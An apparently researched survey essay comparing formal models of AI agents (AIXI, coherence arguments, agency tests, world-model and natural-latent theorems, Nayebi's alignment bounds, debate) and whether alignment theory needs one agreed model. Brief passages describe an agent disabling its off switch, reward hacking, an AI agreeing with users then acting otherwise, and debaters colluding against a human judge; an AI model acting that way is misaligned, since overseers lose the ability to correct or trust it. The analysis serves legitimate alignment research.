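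Before theorists can ask what AIXI predicts will happen if someone rewrites its program (the last row of the table), they have to make the agent part of the world it models, as Meulemans and colleagues do with their embedded agents.

The main attempts to find common ground among these three models look for a form that every competent agent must have, a test for whether something is an agent, or knowledge and concepts that different agents must share. They don't translate the models into one another.

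### Coherence arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, has argued that many theorems lead to the same description of a competent agent. The agent assigns each outcome a probability and a utility, a number that measures how much it values the outcome. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. He argues that an agent that doesn't fit this description will sometimes leave itself worse off by its own standards.

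The usual illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay 1 cent to swap a drink for one it prefers. It starts with juice. A trader sells it coffee for the juice and 1 cent, then tea for the coffee and 1 cent, then juice for the tea and 1 cent. The agent has its juice back and is 3 cents poorer. An expected-utility maximiser can't have these preferences, because the utility of tea would have to be higher than itself.

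In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no theorem proves the claim the argument depends on. The theorems that people usually cite, such as those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and of Leonard Savage, prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. They don't prove that an agent that violates an axiom will choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards.

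Thornley focuses on completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent might prefer tea with a biscuit to plain tea, yet have no preference between either of these and coffee. It is not exactly indifferent between plain tea and coffee, because it would then prefer tea with a biscuit to coffee.

This agent might also lose out to the trader by swapping tea with a biscuit for coffee, and then the coffee for plain tea. It can avoid this by never accepting an option it likes less than one it has already given up, so after giving up the tea with a biscuit, it refuses plain tea. The trader then can't exploit it. Yet no utility function describes the agent's preferences, because coffee would need the same utility as both kinds of tea.

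Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the beliefs and utility function Savage's theorem constructs to fit an agent's choices may have nothing to do with what the agent has learned. For example, someone might fit both to a system that acts completely at random. They add that most current AI systems don't satisfy Savage's assumptions.

Coherence arguments belong to the third step of the check, which is to defend the choice of models. They offer a reason to study expected-utility maximisers that doesn't depend on wanting a particular theorem to be true. The money pump is a good reason to exclude circular preferences, but Thornley's example shows that the money pump doesn't exclude incomplete ones. Even a successful coherence argument would settle little about behaviour, because AIXI maximises expected utility whether its prior is dogmatic or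 ordinary, yet with a dogmatic prior it may pull the worse lever forever.

### Tests for whether a system is an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts with a system and tests whether an agent model fits it at all, by comparing two kinds of description of its behaviour. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The paper calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind of description, averaged over many possible devices or goals, and uses Bayes' rule to get the probability that the system is an agent.

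One test compared agent and device descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description fit much better.

On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. If agents always keep the same goal, this path is about 10^12 times as probable for a device as for an agent, but if agents can switch goals, the same path is more than 10^14 times as probable for an agent as for a device.

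The method therefore needs a boundary around the system, a record of its inputs and outputs, a set of possible goals, and prior weights for goals and devices. Orseau and colleagues also consider a universal version that covers all computable devices and reward functions. This version would reverse AIXI by inferring rewards from actions, and it would again require choosing a universal machine.

A program that takes a goal and works out the best action is itself a device. By the invariance theorem for description length, describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. So however long we observe a system, the evidence can favour an agent over a device by at most a constant factor.

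To weaken this effect, Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises devices for computing time. But the penalty does not count the planning in an agent description, so everything may look like an agent. They propose compensating by counting each bit in the description of a goal twice. As with multiplication on a RAM, the result depends on the counting rules, and the first step of the check requires theorists to fix them.

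In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

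The main example is a mouse in the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If experimenters make the cheese more likely to be on the left and let the mouse learn this, it starts going left.

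The experimenters can also find out what the mouse values. If they make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove the algorithm correct under five assumptions. Someone has to choose the variables first, and experimenters must be able to change how each variable depends on the others in ways the agent can learn about. The proof also assumes that agents always maximise expected utility, so the algorithm can't provide independent support for the coherence arguments.

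The paper also gives an algorithm for translating a diagram of decisions and goals back into a diagram of causes. This completes the second step of the check, translating in both directions, for two ways of describing the same system, but it doesn't relate two different kinds of agent.

The two definitions can disagree about trained networks. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward) is generally not an agent once training has stopped, because it no longer adapts, but that the system that includes the training process is. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which can play well without searching ahead. They think there is a strong case for describing it as an agent, since "it wants to win at the game of go" is much simpler than a long list of weights. A theorem about agents might therefore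 apply to the finished network under one definition, but only to the network together with its training process under the other.

### Agency and frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring a system's agency requires first making some arbitrary choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system has each of these properties requires such a choice.

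We can draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings in more than one place. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person explores a room with a stick, and we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, we can draw an AI agent's boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and this choice may change quantities such as the best policy. Whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on the causal variables we choose, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.

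Behaviour constrains even less which goals we can attribute to a system. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if that were its goal. A reward function that is always zero fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Whether a system is adaptive depends on what we count as a change. A fixed rule that maps inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in the action counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

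Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical. They don't define reference frames mathematically or prove that agency depends on them, and they leave open how to choose a frame. Orseau and colleagues' two-balloon experiment does provide a numerical example of such dependence, since allowing agents to switch goals reversed the result.

The argument helps with the first step of the check by listing choices that theorists have to state before they compare agents. But it doesn't show that agent models have nothing like polynomial time in common. Membership in P is the same on all the usual machines even though step counts vary. To find something similar for agents, theorists would have to say which frames are reasonable and prove that some coarser claim stays the same across them. Abel and colleagues give examples where the frame changes the answer, but these don't settle whether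 a coarser question would have the same answer in every reasonable frame.

### What capable agents must know

Richens and colleagues prove that if a system succeeds at certain tasks, its behaviour contains a world model. They assume nothing else about the system, so they avoid asking what counts as an agent. They use *world model* to mean an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. The term is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and people also use it for video generators and learned simulators.

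The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, sees the current state, and doesn't act at random. It receives a goal, which is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

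If n is greater than 1, an algorithm can then estimate any transition probability p from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

```
√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

Suppose p is 0.3 and the agent always achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible chance, so δ = 0.1. The error is then at most 0.048 if the agent can handle sequences of 201 sub-goals, and at most 0.024 if it can handle sequences of 801.

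The proof works by offering the agent bets on p. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability p = 0.3. We tell the agent to return to the button and press it ten times, and let it choose between two ways to succeed. It can step left first and succeed if the door opens at most r times, or step right first and succeed if the door opens more than r times. Its first step shows which of the two it considers more likely.

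| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left |

The best agent switches from right to left at r = 3, which means p is between about 0.26 and 0.35. More presses would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch early or late. If δ = 0.4, it may step left at r = 2, because 0.383 is more than 60 percent of 0.617. But it can't make this mistake when the two chances are far apart, so its choices still limit the possible values of p.

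The theorem applies only to agents whose goals extend over several steps. An agent that cares only about the next state has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether its two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any useful estimate of these probabilities from such an agent's choices.

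They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that can't fully see the current state. A further result for deterministic agents needs only goals with two alternatives, and its error falls faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

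Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it, and after the first choice it can do no better than move at random. Nothing penalises the agent for taking a long time, and Cifuentes warns that the result might be false if the agent also had to be quick.

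The original theorem comes close to a simulation theorem for agents. If two agents in the same environment both satisfy its assumptions, and each recovered model is within 0.048 of the truth, the two models differ by at most 0.096. This bounds the loss for the second step of the check, whatever the agents' internal design. The theorem also helps with the third step, since Richens and colleagues define their agents by a measurable level of success.

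The theorem does little to clarify how AIXI, logical inductors and trained networks relate. A logical inductor takes no actions. AIXI pursues reward instead of following instructions, may face environments where it cannot return to earlier states, and can perform far below the optimum if its prior is dogmatic. A trained network might satisfy the theorem's conditions, but someone would have to show that it succeeds at enough long goals.

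The bound also covers only predictions. Two agents may both know that pressing a button will switch them off, but one may press it when asked and the other refuse. The theorem doesn't recover an agent's own goals, because it takes the instructions as given. Richens and colleagues add that finding a world model in an agent's policy doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

### Translating concepts

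Two agents can make the same predictions using different internal concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. It represents concepts as latent variables, which are quantities an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. For example, temperature is a latent variable for someone who sees only the movements of molecules.

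Suppose that Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, such as two distant regions of a gas, and make the same predictions about them. Each agent's model has a latent variable that fully explains how the two parts are related, so once we know its value, we learn nothing more about one part by observing the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation.

Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers, whichever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either part of the world is enough to determine it. They call a latent that meets both conditions natural. For two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium, the temperature is approximately natural, because we can measure it in either region and, given the temperature, the detailed movements in the two regions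 are nearly independent.

Redundancy is sufficient because each part then determines Alice's latent. Any information the parts share must be in Bob's latent, which explains the whole relationship between them. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use the first part as his latent. This choice trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's guarantee holds only if the first part determines her latent. The same argument applies to the second part.

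The conditions only have to hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits of entropy, where an unknown fair coin toss has 1 bit. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation with error a, and either part leaves at most b bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most a + 2b bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

They illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, and seeing it leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so a is 0. The bound then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

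Some pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. Suppose two lamps are each on half the time and match 90 percent of the time. Every combination of on and off is possible, so the only latent that can be determined with certainty from either lamp alone is a constant, which doesn't explain why the lamps usually match. The state of the first lamp does explain it, but observing the second lamp leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that state, almost half of the original 1 bit.

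When a natural latent exists, the theorem provides much of the second step of the check. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other, and the error bound applies in both directions. But the theorem doesn't limit the time needed to compute the translation, which could be exponential.

The agents must also agree on their predictions about the two parts. AIXI agents with different universal machines may disagree at first, and separately trained networks usually disagree about some inputs. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' work on shared representations as evidence that concepts often converge in practice. However, later tests on larger collections found only coarse agreement.

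For the fourth step, finding out which claims survive, natural latents could help people carry over claims about what an agent knows, but not about what it will do. Two agents can have exactly the same concept of temperature while one tries to heat the gas and the other tries to cool it.

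## Does alignment theory need one agreed agent model?

Researchers disagree about whether the lack of a translation between AIXI, logical inductors and trained networks slows the field's progress. Some want to find shared concepts before proving much else. Some think they already have a working model, some expect several models to coexist, and some think they can make progress without deciding what an agent is.

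### Finding the concepts first

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of agency. *Agent Foundations*, a page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion takes place, describes "fundamental confusions about intelligent agents" and notes that some researchers think alignment depends on resolving them. Dovetail runs a research fellowship in the field. Its *Pre-paradigmatic* uses terms from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn to say that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. It adds that they largely agree on which problems they want to solve, so many of Dovetail's own projects look for definitions.

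Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student advised by Marcus Hutter, questioned this view in *We are confused about agency* (2026). He pointed out that statistics, economics, game theory and several other fields already have formal accounts of agency, and that these share powerful concepts such as probability. He thought it about 65 percent likely that "confused" is the wrong word. He preferred to name particular points of confusion, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

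A commenter replied that biology before Darwin also had an extensive literature and shared concepts. Biologists classified species in great detail without the idea that explained where species come from. The commenter had searched several fields for the missing ideas about agency and found little. Wyeth suspects that the theory of agency today is more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, but admits he doesn't know the history well enough to be sure.

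Complexity theory gives each side some support. Its theorists accumulated results without an agreed definition of a computational step, so a field can build on earlier work before its concepts are settled. But they did agree on what a machine was supposed to do with a string, so they could check whether two machines did the same thing. Alignment theorists can't check whether two theorems about correction concern the same property until somebody defines "lets itself be corrected".

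### Expected utility as the working model

Another commenter, who according to Wyeth rejects expected-utility maximisation, disagreed that the field lacks a paradigm. The commenter thinks expected-utility maximisation is the paradigm, though it has "a bunch of anomalies and limitations", and that researchers should concentrate on the clearest anomalies because these are clues to a better theory. The commenter compares this to physics before Einstein, when equations that used space and time made accurate predictions although the concepts behind them were about to change.

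The off-switch game shows what the existing model can do. Nayebi (2025) recounts in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that a rational agent will leave its off switch alone if it is uncertain how good its plan is and treats the human's decision as evidence. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits, and the user knows whether the plan is bad and switches the robot off if it is, the expected value is 6, so the robot waits. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting, and if it thought the user would decide wrongly more than 40 percent of the time, it would do better to disable the switch.

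The anomalies are also concrete. AIXI maximises expected reward but can't represent itself as part of the world, and an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation without a utility function.

Wyeth agrees that expected utility works well for ideal agents, but sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of bounded agents, which have limited time and memory. In another reply, a commenter argues that flaws in a paradigm usually point to a better one, and that a full theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth correctly answers that this describes what such a theory would look like if it existed, but doesn't show that it exists. The commenter who raised the anomalies then accepts that the argument assumes there is a clean theory to find.

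### Several models side by side

Wyeth expects that "There can simply be different paradigms for modeling different aspects of agency." He compares agency with life. Living things share a good deal, including evolution, DNA and thermodynamic limits, but they use many different mechanisms, and biologists don't look for one equation that covers them all.

Researchers outside agent foundations also question whether agency is a single property that a system either has or lacks. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes AI systems as exercising "some degree of agency" and defines agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. Timaite and Castelle dispute an assumption they find in decades of AI research, that agency belongs purely to an individual. If they are right, a model that starts by separating one agent from its environment, as AIXI does, may leave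 out part of agency.

The commenter who compared the field with early biology accepts that much of the detail will never reduce to a short theory, but thinks the important parts might. A laptop's operating system has to handle a mouse, a keyboard, a screen and a network, and no theory will remove that complexity. But its design is still far easier to understand than its machine code.

If theorists keep several models without a way to translate between them, they also have to repeat their work for each one. For example, the off-switch calculation uses a number for the value of each outcome. An agent with incomplete preferences has no such numbers, so working out whether it would leave its switch alone requires a new analysis.

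### How much agents have to communicate

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, tries to prove limits that hold for a wide range of systems. He treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement among N agents, some human and some artificial, on M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective scores every possible state of a task between 0 and 1. The agents don't know the exact state, so each has an expected score for each objective. They exchange messages until their expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ, for every pair of agents and every objective.

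A small example shows how messages help. Four states are equally likely, and the objective is 1 in state 1 and 0 in the others. Alice can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Rob, a robot, can tell whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. The true state is 1. Alice says her estimate of the objective is 1/2, which tells Rob that the state is 1 or 2. He already knew that it was 1 or 3, so it must be 1, and he says his estimate is 1. He would have said 0 if the state were 2, so Alice now also knows that the state is 1.

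Here Alice and Rob started with the same prior probabilities. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideal reasoners with a common prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that two of them need only about 1/(δε²) messages to agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however many states there are. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, ignoring constant factors.

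Nayebi drops the assumption of a common prior, because an AI system and its users may start with different expectations. His agents first exchange enough messages to construct a common prior, then follow Aaronson's method. For two agents and one objective, the earlier version of his paper gives a bound of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of states. If a 40-bit string describes each state, D is about 10^12, and the bound rises from 1,000 messages to about a trillion.

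These figures are upper limits, and a cleverer method might need fewer messages. Nayebi also proves lower limits. For some choices of objectives and priors, no method can succeed with fewer than about M · N² · log₂(1/ε) bits. This is roughly what the agents would need if every pair of them had to exchange a number to accuracy ε for each objective separately. For five objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01, it comes to 5 × 100 × 6.64, or about 3,300 bits, which is little more than 400 bytes. The result looks very different if the agents have a separate objective for every state, or if they have to change their minds gradually:

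| Objectives | Methods of communication allowed | Bits needed, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any | 3,300 |
| 2^40, one for each state | Any | 7 × 10^14 |
| 5 | Gradual only | 5.5 × 10^13 |

The last row assumes that each bit of a message changes the relevant probabilities by at most a constant factor, that the agents build their common prior in a particular way, and that their priors start 0.1 apart on Nayebi's measure. It also sets some conditions on what the agents know at the start. His lower bound on communication grows with the number of states only under such assumptions. The choice of model therefore still matters, though the model is now one of communication.

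Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable, and that developers should agree on a small set of objectives. The lower bound supports this for the worst case. It doesn't show that human values are a worst case, since one message about honesty may also give the agents much of what they need to know about privacy.

One comment on Nayebi's *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a summary of his work, pointed out that a language model's training data may contain 30 trillion tokens, or about 10^15 bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Another comment objected that the bound applies whether developers supply the bits during training or later. Both points are correct. The 7 × 10^14 bits in the table would fit into that much data, if the data happened to contain the right information. But every extra bit in the description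 of a state doubles the number of objectives, and with 60-bit descriptions the requirement would be about 8 × 10^20 bits.

### From ideal to limited agents

Nayebi's working principle is that people should avoid in practice anything that is "already inefficient in the theoretically ideal setting". His ideal agents have unlimited computing power, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, know what information the others started with, and honestly try to agree. A system that deceives its users doesn't fit this description, but its deception would hardly make agreement easier. So a limit proved for ideal agents can be useful even if nobody has a good model of real ones.

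The principle works in only one direction, so a proof that ideal agents can agree quickly doesn't show that limited agents can. Nayebi considers agents that can evaluate an objective in a given state and draw random samples from one another's beliefs, but have no complete description of the objective or the beliefs. He also requires that their conversation be hard for an outside observer to distinguish from one between ideal agents.

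For two ideal agents with a common prior and very loose requirements (ε = δ = 1/2), Aaronson's formula gives about 8 messages. Nayebi estimates that limited agents simulating them would need so many evaluations and samples that the number has about 19 trillion digits. This corresponds to the overhead when one machine simulates another. The estimate is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't rule out faster agreement by other means.

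Nayebi does prove that some difficulty is unavoidable for methods that rely on sampling in this way. If two agents' beliefs differ only about an event that happens once in a million cases, they need about a million samples to notice. The event might be a system getting a high reward for doing something harmful. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward, is inevitable somewhere when the number of states is large, and that testers should concentrate on the states where mistakes are most dangerous. The inference depends on treating beliefs as black boxes. If somebody could read the relevant belief directly from a network's weights, they wouldn't have to wait for the rare event to occur.

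The theorem also doesn't cover what happens after agreement. An AI system could agree with its users about which action is best and then do something else.

### Debate before a limited judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other while a human decides who wins. The theory models the human as a verifier limited to polynomial time, and the debaters as provers that may have far more computing power.

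A weak judge can settle a dispute about a very long calculation because the debaters do most of the computing. Suppose one debater claims a calculation of 1,048,576 steps ends in "yes" and the other claims it ends in "no". The judge asks both for the state of the calculation at the halfway point. If their answers match, the disagreement arises in the second half, and otherwise it arises in the first. After 20 such halvings, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check, so a debater who has answered truthfully throughout will win.

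The same method works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Solving one may take exponentially many steps, but the judge needs only polynomially many halvings, and each intermediate state is short enough to read. Nayebi reports that if the debaters can also cross-examine each other, the judge can decide the problems in NEXP, the class of problems that a guessing machine can solve in exponential time.

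The debaters' workload is less realistic. To answer the judge's first question, an honest debater may have to carry out half of an exponentially long calculation. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras therefore published a version in 2023 in which the debaters must also be efficient. Nayebi objects that this version leaves out tasks that an AI system can do efficiently but can't record in a form that a person could check in polynomial time. He also points out that the theory depends on the human judge being correct and unbiased.

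Complexity theorists have proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a coin-tossing, polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any PSPACE problem. The proof rewrites the whole calculation as algebra, which is impossible if some steps involve asking a person for their judgement. The halving method avoids this problem because the judge only has to ask the person about the last disputed step.

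These theorems require only that an AI system plays to win and is good enough at the game. It can have any beliefs or none. The theorems don't depend on the choice of computer either, because polynomial time and PSPACE are the same on all the usual machines. But someone still has to show that training produces such debaters. Two copies of the same network might learn to cooperate against the judge, in which case the theorems wouldn't apply.

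### Trained networks as the common object

Researchers who experiment on trained networks can reply that they already share an object of study. They can run the same test on the same model and compare results without agreeing on what an agent is. Wyeth, although a theorist, provides part of their case by calling AI safety "fundamentally an engineering problem, not a scientific problem". The aim is to produce a safe system, much as the moon programme aimed to land people on the moon. He grants that engineers may have to do some science, but they can choose which questions to answer based on what stands between them and the goal.

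One reply to Wyeth uses his own example to argue against him, comparing AI safety today to rocketry at about the time of the rocket equation. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation, which relates a rocket's speed to its fuel, in 1903, 66 years before the first moon landing. On this view, researchers don't yet have the science the engineering would need.

Nayebi criticizes current work for concentrating on particular families of models and producing hardly any guarantees. In 2025 he conceded that this focus "makes practical sense for now", but added that nobody can experiment on systems more capable than those that exist. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about future systems.

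Work on emergent misalignment shows that researchers can build on and correct earlier experiments without a theory of agents. But the results varied so much between networks that they can't treat trained networks as a single kind of object, and have to check which networks each finding applies to.

### Has the disagreement slowed the field?

If the lack of a common model is a serious obstacle, we should expect theorists to have trouble using one another's theorems. Theorists who work within a single kind of model don't have this trouble. Nayebi's proof extends a theorem by Ziv Hellman to get a common prior, then applies Aaronson's bound with small changes, and Aaronson had built on Aumann. All four describe ideal reasoners who start with probabilities and learn by ruling out states. Theorists also borrow from other fields. LessWrong's list of posts on agent foundations includes explanations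 of the internal model principle from control theory and a generalisation of the good regulator theorem from cybernetics. The theory of debate takes its main tools from complexity theory.

A theorem that carries over from one agent model to another is harder to find. Nayebi presents debate as a special case of his framework in which two agents must agree exactly, so that ε and δ are both zero. But his upper bound of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages grows without limit as ε and δ approach zero, so it gives no useful information about debate, even though debate fits the definitions. A more convincing example would be a proof that the off-switch result holds for agents with incomplete preferences, or an experiment in which a trained network behaved as that result predicts.

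Disputes also differ in whether anyone has identified a result that would settle them. Researchers got conflicting results on whether larger models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment, and someone could settle this by running Domingues and colleagues' tests on larger models. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, neither side had named a result that would change its mind about whether a clean theory of bounded agents exists when one participant concluded that they were "disagreeing on priors" and left.

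The dispute about coherence arguments is partly about words and partly about what kinds of systems are possible. In a reply to Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), one critic objects to the use of the word "coherence", calling the title "straightforwardly wrong" because the theorems people cite are real and do concern a kind of coherence. The critic also asks for a realistic example of a highly intelligent, economically useful system with incomplete preferences, which people could provide by building one.

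Theorists can use one another's theorems without agreeing on definitions, just as complexity theorists share simulation proofs while disagreeing about which machines are reasonable. Both sides of the coherence dispute accept von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem but disagree about whether capable AI systems will satisfy its axioms.
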